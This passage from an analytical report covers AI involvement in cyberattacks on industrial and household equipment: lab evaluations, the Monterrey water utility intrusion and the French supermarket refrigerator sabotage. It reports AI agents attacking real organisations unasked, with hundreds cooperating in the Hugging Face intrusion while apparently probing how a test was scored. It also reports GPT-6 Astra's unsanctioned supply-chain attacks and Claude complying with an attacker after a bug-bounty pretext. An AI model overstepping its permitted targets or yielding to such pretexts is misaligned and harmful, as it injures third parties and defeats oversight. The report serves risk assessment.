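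*Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, in another Turkish newspaper, Yeniçağ, gives a less alarming figure from the same study, a complete success rate of only 17.9% to 31.9% for those three models. Frenos says the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. These are serious faults, because an attacker who lacks a necessary password can't carry out any step that depends on it. An expert could fill some of the gaps, but a novice might not notice them.

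Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. The best foreign one produced workable plans in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. The gap between open-weight and closed models may not last, since AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Some tests require the AI to act on its plans. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's system, running automatically, solved 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 industrial security contest. This is the company's own account, and contest organisers write challenges that have solutions, while an attacker's problem at a real plant may have none.

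Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says this took far less time than it otherwise would have. PNNL (2026) describes using AI to reconstruct a reported attack so that defenders can better protect against it. An attacker could benefit from the same speed, but reconstructing a known attack is easier than devising one for an unfamiliar plant.

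### Moving a robotic arm

The clearest physical effect in these tests comes from another Booz Allen study, published in October 2026. In its Virginia laboratory, the firm built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes.

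Booz Allen tested two models, which it did not name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study. The firm gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents or source code. In the last test, an agent found the robotic arm, took administrative control, mapped its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it.

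The models needed human approval before exploiting any flaw or causing a physical effect. The tests therefore can't show how often an unsupervised model would break the robot arm or expose the attack, because the person giving approval may have prevented such mistakes. Moving an arm within its limits is also much easier than using it to ruin products without anyone noticing.

The SCADA test is more relevant to covert manipulation. A model found that one SCADA gateway already had authorised connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. It recognised that it could send commands to the PLCs while showing the operators false information. This could hide sabotage, but the model actually took over the operators' full screens, which would be obvious to any operator. To deceive them, it would have had to invent levels, temperatures and flows that stayed consistent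 with each other throughout the attack.

Firewalls and network separation slowed or blocked certain actions, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found a way around these defences. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The results therefore partly reflect how poorly industrial equipment checks who is sending it commands.

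Booz Allen's main conclusion is that the models did in one run what usually takes several specialists and days of work. That speedup seems believable, but Booz Allen compared the models with how long such work usually takes, which is less reliable than timing a human team on the same equipment.

### People with and without AI

A controlled trial can measure AI uplift more directly. AISI commissioned one from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Only half had access to AI tools.

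Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, meaning that any difference between the groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The participants generally struggled even with AI, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. The trial is evidence against the view that a chatbot turns a beginner into a capable hacker, though it doesn't prove that AI was useless to the participants.

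This reassurance may already be out of date. In the same follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI available in April 2026 makes hacking much more accessible than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An agent can do the work itself, so its user no longer has to understand advice and carry it out. A novice with a good agent might then achieve roughly what the agent can do alone, which would make cyber-range results a better guide to uplift than they were for chatbots.

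AI can also waste an expert's time. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises a study of people who used AI for reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). When the AI confidently reported a flaw that did not exist, experts often believed it and sometimes spent much longer on that part of the program than they would have without AI. But the study also found that AI narrowed the gap between novices and experts, so novices may gain the most from it.

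There seems to be no controlled trial comparing how well people attack the same industrial equipment, such as a PLC, with and without AI. RAND's challenges covered general hacking skills, and AISI did not measure how much the models in Zero Energy could help a human attacker. The US agencies' claim that AI dramatically reduces the expertise needed to attack industrial systems has apparently not been tested in this way, though it may well be right.

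### An attack that nobody requested

These tests measure ability, since the testers told the models to attack. AISI has also tested whether models attack targets they were not asked to attack. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they rely on, such as a supplier's software.

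This finding doesn't necessarily mean the newer model is more inclined to attack, since a less skilled model might try just as often and fail more. The finding also comes from simulations, so it can't show how often the model would attack in ordinary use.

Even so, the finding weakens the argument that an AI agent will stay within its task unless someone tells it to go further. Agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests have also taken unsanctioned action against real organisations. Overstepping to complete a task is different from trying to wreck a pump, and the simulation provides no evidence that agents would try to cause such damage. But an agent that goes through the control network to reach something else could still stop a machine by accident.

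### From the range to a working plant

The most obvious difference between AISI's cyber ranges and a real plant is that the ranges had no defenders to investigate an alert, isolate a computer or phone a colleague at the pump. This difference matters less at a small waterworks at night, where defenders may be slow or absent, than at a refinery with a staffed control room.

The tests also set the goal in advance. In Zero Energy, for example, the models had to recover one particular administrator's password data, and they could tell when they had it. A saboteur who wants to wear out a pump over several months has to decide which change would do this and then find out whether it is working. That feedback may take weeks, and it comes from sensors that were installed to run the pump and may not measure the damage.

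A simulated plant also contains only the physics its designers included. If they left out corrosion, a model can't learn to exploit it, and if they made a valve close instantly, the model may rely on a speed that no real valve has. Booz Allen partly avoided this problem by using real controllers and a real arm. But nobody was trying to keep production going on that equipment, and the models did not have to damage a continuous process such as water treatment while keeping its measurements within normal limits.

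Finally, testers can reset a range after each failure, so a model with a 30% success rate can get ten attempts. An attacker on a real network may get only one. The attempt to extend Forescout's exploit disabled the researchers' laboratory PLC. In a working plant, the same mistake could stop a machine and bring a technician to the cabinet before the covert part of the attack had begun.

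## Case reports in which AI took part

In January 2026, an intruder searched the office network of a Mexican water utility for things to steal, using commercial AI models for much of the work that testers give to models in a cyber range. Reports of such cases describe what attackers and AI systems did outside the laboratory, but the people who write them often have something to sell or defend.

### A water utility in Monterrey

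Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files in late February 2026. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped it study the files concerning Monterrey's water and drainage utility. For its *AI in the Breach*, Dragos examined more than 350 of these files, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

The utility was one victim of a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports Gambit's figures of at least nine public bodies and 195 million stolen records. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The size of the campaign is uncertain,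 but Gambit and Dragos agree that AI did much of the work.

A human attacker directed the campaign and divided the work between Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while the GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. When Claude got stuck, the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice, including how to move through a network and how likely detection was, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

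The models' safeguards slowed the attacker but did not stop the campaign. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker had presented the requests as work for a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

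Claude's main output was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which it kept revising as the attacker reported what worked. A second program, for controlling compromised computers, went from basic to fully working within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of development to hours. The techniques were old and publicly documented.

After breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, though the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT). The gateway passes data between the control systems and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds that Claude classified the gateway as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure and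 recommended it as a priority target.

The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses. All of them failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached any control system or gained a view of the utility's operations, and no disruption to the water supply has been reported. According to SOCRadar, about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids leaked from the utility.

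#### How much the discovery of the gateway proves

Nobody had prompted Claude to look for industrial systems, but it identified the gateway while carrying out an attack that a person had ordered. An attacker who asks for a search of a network presumably wants to hear about anything valuable in it. The case is therefore an example of AI used as a tool, and it provides very little evidence about whether a model would attack a waterworks for reasons of its own.

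Claude helped the attacker by recognising the industrial target. Dragos argues that far more attackers understand office computers than industrial ones, and that AI will now point the first group towards industrial targets they would have overlooked. This attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, which fits the argument, but a curious intruder could also have searched for the product's name online. AI's advantage is probably that it can do this for every server on a network with almost no effort, within hours of the break-in.

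Directing an attacker to a gateway doesn't give them a reason to sabotage it. This attacker gave up after two rounds of password guessing and went back to stealing data. Even if a guess had worked, the attacker would still have needed to understand what the pumps and valves behind the gateway did. Of the five conditions for a physical attack, the attacker failed at access. But a single password seems to have stopped the attacker, which is less reassuring than several separate barriers would have been.

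WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a note from a security body for water utilities, concludes that AI is making attacks on operational technology (OT) easier but has not introduced new techniques so far. The conclusion is sensible but relies on Dragos' findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

CovertSwarm, another security firm, disputes one step in Gambit's account of the wider campaign. Some of the wording might suggest that Claude found valid passwords on the open internet by itself, which CovertSwarm considers extremely unlikely. It thinks the attacker already had the passwords or Claude made educated guesses, and it suspects imprecise marketing language. The scripts, which Dragos also examined, are much better evidence of what the AI did.

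#### A later campaign with weaker evidence

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a related pattern later in 2026, in which attackers targeted a transport organisation, government ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The team describes data theft but mentions no access to control systems.

In this case, Unit 42 inferred AI's role partly from the attackers' behaviour. The attackers struggled to copy sensitive files and tried a series of numbered scripts, each fixing a fault in the last. Unit 42 calls this consistent with the use of a language model, but it is also consistent with a person who is bad at writing scripts. Better evidence came from a server the attackers used, which hosted a chat interface for working with several AI models. The interface makes it likely that they used AI, but it doesn't show which scripts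 the AI wrote.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

Five US agencies published an advisory on 19 August 2026 that concerns PLCs themselves, so it is closer to physical equipment than the Monterrey case. But there is much less public evidence that AI was involved.

According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, the intruders look for internet-accessible Siemens S7 controllers with outdated software or weak or default passwords. They then use AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts use a free software library that can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program. The activity covers five series of S7 controllers, and NSA (2026) lists the targeted sectors as manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

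The agencies do not name an attacker, say how many victims there were, or explain how they know that AI generated the scripts. They could have learned it from an attacker's chat logs, from an AI company's records, or only from the style of the code, and these would not be equally convincing. The agencies may well have secret intelligence that confirms it, but outsiders cannot check.

It is also unclear how far the intruders have gone. In one place, the agencies say the intruders are both reading and writing the controllers' data, "potentially" to scout, test their tools or prepare later attacks. In another, they say the intruders are using read access to prepare for future write operations. Writing to a controller can change what the machine does, whereas reading its memory normally does not. If AI-generated scripts have already written to controllers in working plants, the intruders have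 the means to disturb a process and may have tested them. The agencies report no damage, and they list safety incidents and broken equipment only as possible consequences.

#### The claim about skill and time

There is good evidence for some version of the agencies' claim that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to develop attack scripts. The Monterrey files show that Claude very quickly produced and repaired tools for ordinary computers, and Forescout's experiment showed that a model with expert guidance can help adapt an attack to a different PLC.

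The size of the reduction depends on who the attacker is and what AI replaces. In this case, the free library already handled the specialised part, which was communicating with the controller in its own protocol. A competent programmer could probably write a basic script with that library in about a day, and AI might save most of that time. Someone who can't program might not be able to produce the script without AI. The agencies don't say which kind of attacker they mean, so "dramatically" could be accurate for a beginner but an exaggeration for an experienced attacker.

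A script also doesn't give its user an understanding of the plant. Suppose it reads the number 350 from a controller's memory. That might be a tank level in centimetres, a fan speed or a value left over from an old test. Setting it to zero might stop a pump, or do nothing. An attacker could cause trouble without knowing what the number means, by changing values blindly or halting the controller, and AI-written scripts would make this easier to repeat at many exposed sites. But to wear out a pump without anyone noticing, the attacker has to know what the number means. These intruders might be working towards that knowledge, since the agencies think they are reading data to understand the sites they target.

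### Seven thousand robot vacuums

In the clearest household case, Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, was only trying to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation gamepad. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. When the app he built connected to the servers, about 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, which is based on interviews and a live demonstration.

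The app used a token, which is data that proves a customer's identity to the server. Azdoufal says he used only his own token. The servers accepted it but did not check which vacuums it covered, so it also worked for other customers' vacuums.

#### What the demonstration showed

As the journalist watched, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Using the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, he saw that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was more than 10,000 devices.

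Azdoufal says he had steered vacuums and viewed their cameras remotely, and had tested this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had restricted that access, so he could not drive the colleague's vacuum, see through its camera or listen through its microphone, but he opened his own vacuum's video feed without entering the PIN. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes him as having accidentally commandeered a global surveillance network. The journalist at the demonstration saw a great deal of data from strangers' homes but did not see him move a stranger's vacuum.

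DJI gives a different history of the flaw. It told The Verge that it found the problem in an internal review in late January and released fixes on 8 and 10 February. It said that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says that two independent researchers had reported the same flaw and that it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

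Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw first. In its first statement, DJI wrongly said it had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of vacuums. DJI later explained that the first fix had not reached all its servers. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that Azdoufal shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries.

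#### Whether the AI found the flaw

Accounts differ on what Claude Code did. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's retelling of a Washington Post article, Claude Code found and exploited the flaw autonomously, and Azdoufal noticed only afterwards. In The Verge's account, Azdoufal used Claude Code to analyse DJI's communications, extracted his own token and received everyone's data without bypassing anything.

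In the first version, a coding assistant broke into thousands of devices while its user thought he was building a toy. In the second, the AI did tedious analysis, and the flaw became apparent because the servers returned more data than they should have. Neither version involves an AI with hostile aims. Both could be partly true, since the assistant may have requested more data than its user realised. A record of the session could probably settle the question.

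It is also unclear whether the discovery needed AI. The two researchers DJI mentions reported the same flaw, but DJI does not say whether they used AI or whether Azdoufal was one of them. AI plausibly changed who could stumble on the flaw. Azdoufal works with AI and evidently has technical skills, but he told the journalist that he is not a security professional.

This case is the best real example here of how one shared flaw can reach thousands of homes. The possible harm was mostly spying, because a vacuum can do little physical harm beyond tripping someone. There were only a little over 3,000 power stations. If an intruder could have switched 2 kW through each of them, which nobody has shown, the total would be about 6 MW, spread over many countries, compared with 3,000 MW for the water heaters in the earlier grid example.

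### Agents that attacked real organisations unasked

In the cases so far, a person wanted either to carry out an attack or to control a device with a gamepad. But in several incidents in 2026, AI agents intruded on real organisations without being asked to.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed an intrusion. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

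On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Harmful software made by one model ran on 15 systems. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). Probing may mean only looking for a way in, so this is weaker evidence of harm than Anthropic's disclosures.

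There is no sign so far that any of these agents operated physical equipment. The incidents involved computers, software and websites.

These cases are still the most relevant real evidence about agents that act unasked, because they concern what agents are inclined to do as well as what they can do. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack seemed to come mainly from an attempt to understand how the test was scored, which does not suggest a wish to cause damage. The testers had set the agents a task that involved hacking, and the agents went beyond the permitted targets. Agents that manage a building or search a company's network for faults would usually have no such task, so these cases are not grounds for assuming that they would overstep as often.

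In an analysis of grid attacks for GovAI, Van der Merwe treated coordinating many operations as the main obstacle. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack without a person organising them. However, they were all attacking one target, and it was a type of system familiar to AI models. Attacking dozens of substations with different equipment would be much harder, and the case does not show that the agents could have done it.

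It's worrying that the victim reported the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, because OpenAI had good reason to watch those agents closely and had access to their messages. A company that runs a few agents to manage its heating would probably notice less.

### How the cases compare

The evidence for AI's involvement varies as much as the attacks do.

| Case | What a person did | How investigators know AI took part | Furthest point reached | Physical effect |
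|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Ordered and directed the intrusion | Gambit recovered the attacker's files, including AI-written scripts | Login page of an industrial gateway | None found |
| Later campaign in Mexico and Ecuador | Ran the intrusions | Unit 42 found an AI chat interface on the attackers' server and inferred the rest | Computers holding sensitive data | None reported |
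| Siemens S7 controllers | Not described in detail | The five agencies give no basis | Exposed PLCs, with the extent of any changes unclear | None reported |
| DJI robot vacuums | Asked for help with a gamepad app | Azdoufal described his use of Claude Code | Data from more than 10,000 devices, and reportedly control of some vacuums | No harm reported |
| Hugging Face and similar incidents | Set up a test or training run | The AI companies identified their own agents | Computer systems of real organisations | No sign of any |

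None of these cases includes a confirmed act of physical sabotage. In the cases that came closest to industrial machinery, AI contributed either a failed login attempt or a set of scripts whose effects the agencies have not described. This is fairly good evidence that AI-enabled sabotage was not causing obvious, large-scale damage by late 2026, but much weaker evidence about damage that is hard to notice or attackers who are still preparing.

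### Who tells the story

Several of these reports come from companies that sell security products. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes from the Monterrey case that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that owners also need to monitor these networks. That may be right, but the attack it describes failed because the attacker could not get past a password. On a page promoting its full report, Dragos calls the case the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". Someone who read only that page would probably not realize that the attacker never got into that environment.

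In the same analysis, Dragos writes that current models provide no new industrial capabilities, that it has not seen autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure in its investigations, and that some public discussion has amplified hype. Dragos has a product to sell and gains little from these statements, so they are more credible than its advertising.

Other parties have an interest in playing an incident down. DJI wants customers to trust its vacuums, and Mexican authorities have reasons to deny that someone stole their records. AI companies have mixed incentives, because disclosing that a model is dangerous embarrasses them but also advertises how capable it is. Government agencies want plant owners to take exposed controllers off the internet, so they have a reason to stress what could go wrong. All these parties' facts may still be true, but words such as "autonomous", "theoretical" and "dramatically"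 deserve more suspicion than a count of files or a date.

### Which cases come to light

Companies that run AI models can search their records for misuse, but those records cover only their own models. The Monterrey attacker used models from two companies, so neither had the whole conversation. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. Even when a company has the complete record, a request from an attacker posing as a security tester may look just like one from a real tester. A company's list of the misuse it has caught therefore can't show how common misuse is.

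Attackers who are discovered are often careless. Unit 42 says that the people it tracked left a server open to the internet, exposing their scripts and their conversations with AI. It thinks such mistakes remain the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. The known cases are therefore a poor sample. A disciplined group that wanted lasting access to a waterworks would try not to leave its files where researchers could find them, so the published cases probably represent amateurs and thieves better than the groups most able to carry out sabotage.

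Failed attempts are even easier to miss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 people try to use AI against industrial equipment. If 190 give up because the scripts don't work, and researchers write about five of the ten who succeed, readers will see five successes and no failures, even though the success rate was only 5%. The failed password guesses in Monterrey are public only because Gambit recovered the attacker's files. Without those files, the utility might have found some rejected passwords in a log but not known that an AI had chosen them.

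This last problem can lead investigators to undercount or overcount AI's involvement. A script runs the same way whether a model or a person wrote it, so an investigator who sees only the victim's computers may find no trace of AI. The lack of any sign of AI in the French refrigerator attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the attackers worked without it. But an analyst who expects to find AI, given the attention it attracts, may see it in any clumsy series of scripts.

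## Sabotage of connected equipment with no AI shown

In autumn 2026, attackers ruined food in hundreds of European shops by making the refrigerators heat up. The attacks did more confirmed physical damage than all the known cases involving AI, and there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. This makes the attacks a useful baseline for measuring AI uplift.

### The night of 11–12 October

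A commercial freezer regularly defrosts itself by briefly warming its cooling coils to melt the ice on them. In the early hours of 12 October, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems across France and set the defrost function to high temperatures, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a joint report by France's cyber defence and intelligence agencies. The attack spoiled large amounts of stock and started fires in at least 15 cases. The report does not explain how the fires started, but heaters running for hours longer than usual are an obvious possibility.

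The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. This was probably true of some units but not all. Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* (2026) points out, about a later case in Sweden, that a setting of 50°C does not show that the food got that hot. Poireault's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (2026) reports that attackers changed a freezer's setting from −22°C to 150°C at a shop near Bordeaux, but a shop freezer seems very unlikely to get that hot. Whether a freezer reached its new setting matters little to the shopkeeper, because frozen food is ruined long before it reaches 50°C.

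The attackers seem to have tried to delay discovery. Báo Mới (2026), a Vietnamese news site, cites a report that they lengthened the defrost cycle from one hour to eight so that alarms would not sound in time. Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident* reports that they also disabled the alarms in some cases. This hid the attack for part of a night, long enough to spoil the food. CERT-FR's report does not mention false temperature readings like those Claroty had demonstrated in August.

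The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. If the loss was €30 million across 300 shops, that would be about €100,000 per shop. More than a month later, there was still no official figure for the total damage. Even a total of €200 million would be about 0.2% of the $100 billion in van der Merwe's scenario of an attack on the US grid.

Besides supermarkets, CERT-FR lists several small butchers, an abattoir and some cooperative food factories as victims. It also links the attack to simultaneous interference with equipment at small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

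### Why the counts range from 350 to 700

News reports in the first two days gave lower totals than officials did later. The owner of Intermarché said about 150 of its own shops were affected (Kanchwala, 2026, *Hackers Turn Hundreds Of French Supermarket Fridges Into Ovens*). The broadcaster BFMTV counted about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 Coopérative U shops (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*).

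On 13 October, a Reuters article published in The Korea Times as *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* gave a total of at least 350. Economy Minister Roland Lescure told parliament the same day that the attack had affected around 700 sites. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports his figure and unattributed initial estimates of about 500.

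These figures describe the same attack. "At least 350" was a minimum, apparently based on the chains that had reported problems by then, so it does not contradict the higher number. The figure of 700 has the best support, because Paris prosecutors also used it and CERT-FR repeated it on 9 November, after the agencies had had four weeks to check. That is about 7% of France's 10,000 supermarkets. CERT-FR mentions the butchers and food factories in addition to these 700 sites, so the total number of victims was probably somewhat higher.

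### The second wave, 1–2 November

Three weeks later, on the night of 1–2 November, refrigerators and freezers began to heat up in other European countries. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel said the attackers had again switched the units to defrost, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026).

Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* lists eight affected countries, and Infosecurity Magazine lists nine. Seven countries appear on both lists, so together they name ten. The UK, where the NCSC knew of a couple of cases, would be the eleventh. This roughly matches the count of at least 11 in Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026), although that count also includes new victims in France.

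ABC News' *European grocery chains' freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* report more exact numbers from companies.

| Country | Reported extent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium and Luxembourg | About 40 Delhaize shops | Outlook India |
| Belgium | 15 of Carrefour's 700 shops | ABC News |
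| Belgium | 5 Spar shops | TechCentral.ie |
| Sweden | 23 ICA shops, of which 8 had to throw food away | TechCentral.ie |
| Sweden | 7 of more than 800 Coop shops | ABC News |
| Netherlands | 17 businesses, including butchers and cold stores | ABC News |
| Ireland | 13 SuperValu shops | ABC News |
| Finland | A handful of Kesko's 1,100 shops | TechCentral.ie |
| Estonia | At least 1 Selver shop | Cybernews |

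Excluding the Finnish shops, these total about 120 sites. The second wave therefore reached many more countries than the first, but far fewer shops. The damage varied. A butcher in Belgium lost about €15,000 worth of meat after his refrigerators warmed to as much as 18°C, while Carrefour said the problem affected only a few units and kept all its shops open.

On the same night, someone attacked the refrigeration at three regional sites of the French Blood Establishment, the national blood service. Staff, who work there around the clock, received alerts and moved the blood to refrigerators with no network connection. The service reported no effect on blood supplies.

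At an ICA shop in Stockholm, by contrast, the attack happened at about 2 a.m. and employees noticed only hours later, when the food was already ruined. The blood service had working alarms, people awake to respond to them and somewhere else to put the blood, all of which could help even after the intruders got in.

### Why one method worked in so many places

The shops belonged to competing chains, but many had bought the same equipment. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, named controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss and the American company Copeland, which also owns the Italian brand Dixell. All refrigeration of this kind has to defrost, so in every shop the attackers could use a defrost function that the makers had already built and tested.

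Shops also had reasons to put the controllers online. Poireault explains that European law requires shops to keep timestamped records of refrigerator temperatures and to have an alarm in case they rise. A connection also lets technicians find faults without a visit. But neither purpose requires a controller to accept connections from anyone on the internet. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the French Senate on 21 October that the attackers had reached the controllers directly from the internet, with no firewall and only weak passwords in place, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. ANSSI has advised owners since 2014 never to expose industrial equipment in this way, but it cannot force supermarkets to comply.

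Báo Mới cites a count of 2,991 internet-exposed control panels for one Danfoss product on 11 October, 1,825 of them in France. If all 700 attacked sites had used that product, the attackers would have reached about 38% of the French panels, but the true share was lower because some victims had equipment from other makers. Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration services in 99 countries, so many potential targets remained after October.

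The November attacks provide some evidence that a shop's exposure mattered more than which chain it belonged to. All 23 affected ICA shops had connected their equipment outside the company's central network. The smaller Kesko shops in Finland that reported temperature disturbances also ran their refrigeration outside Kesko's central security network. Both chains had many other shops, and neither reported that the attackers had got into its central systems.

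#### How much the age of the equipment explains

The makers emphasised the age of the equipment. Danfoss said that many of the affected units had reached the end of their supported life, no longer received security updates or ran outdated software. It ended support for one affected product line in 2016 and for another in 2021. Copeland said the vulnerable controllers were discontinued models. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, also said that many of the freezers in the November wave were too old to have any update available.

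These statements are probably true, but they put most of the responsibility on owners who failed to replace or update their controllers. If Strubel is right about the weak passwords, an update that only fixed software flaws would not have kept the attackers out. The makers' choices also made updates harder. Kevin Tellier of the French security firm Synacktiv told reporters that technicians have to update some refrigeration systems by plugging a USB stick into each device.

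Accounts differ on whether the attackers used a software flaw. Beaumont thought the November attackers had used the same vulnerability as in October, and ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* refers to a known flaw. Strubel rejected the theory that the October attackers had exploited the flaws researchers had recently published. His account of the October attack deserves more weight because his agency was investigating it, although he spoke only ten days after it happened. His account does not establish how the November attackers got in.

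#### A warning that arrived in time for some

One argument against large-scale sabotage is that a successful attack alerts every other potential victim. Owners had three weeks to react to the French attack, and many did. Sabcobel said most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after October, and it found about 20 affected units among the hundreds of systems it manages. The owners' response may be one reason the second wave reached fewer shops.

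The warning still failed to protect more than a hundred businesses. Coop in Sweden had planned to upgrade its systems because of the French attack, but the intruders struck before it did. Sabcobel's chief executive, Stephan Moelans, said that a thorough fix required physical changes to the refrigeration units as well as a software update. Technicians can make those changes only one site at a time, which is slower than an attacker sending the same command to every exposed controller in one night.

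### How much skill the attackers needed

Amir Preminger, chief technology officer of Claroty, said of the October attack, "I don't think it's sophisticated." Tellier said a 15-year-old could have done it. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint thought the incident revealed more about how exposed the systems were than how capable the attackers were. Strubel's description of weak passwords supports all three.

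Preminger saw signs of deliberate planning, since somebody had to know that defrosting would ruin the stock and then aim the campaign at that result. But this takes very little knowledge of refrigeration, and the controller's manual would probably be enough.

The attackers also worked quickly, changing settings at 700 sites in six hours, or about two sites a minute. A technician at the shop near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests the attack was automated. But automation is not evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can send the same instructions to every address on a list, and people have written such scripts for decades.

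Similar attacks happened before the recent growth of AI. Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026) says Danfoss reported that attackers had targeted 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel in 2022. ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot, came out only at the end of November that year. The attacks in France affected many more shops, but the shops in Israel had much the same weakness, a lack of adequate firewalls or a private connection for remote access.

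According to an Israeli security executive cited by Báo Mới, an attack in May 2026 destroyed freezer compressors at a large Israeli food factory. Compressors are expensive and slow to replace, so such an attack could close a factory for much longer than a night of defrosting would.

In August 2026, refrigerators failed at the grocery stores of at least six American military bases. The Pentagon treats the failures as a suspected cyberattack, and US military investigators have been working with French police on the case, but nobody has publicly established the cause.

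### France blames Iran

On 9 November, the French government blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps that also uses the name CyberAv3ngers. CERT-FR gives four reasons:

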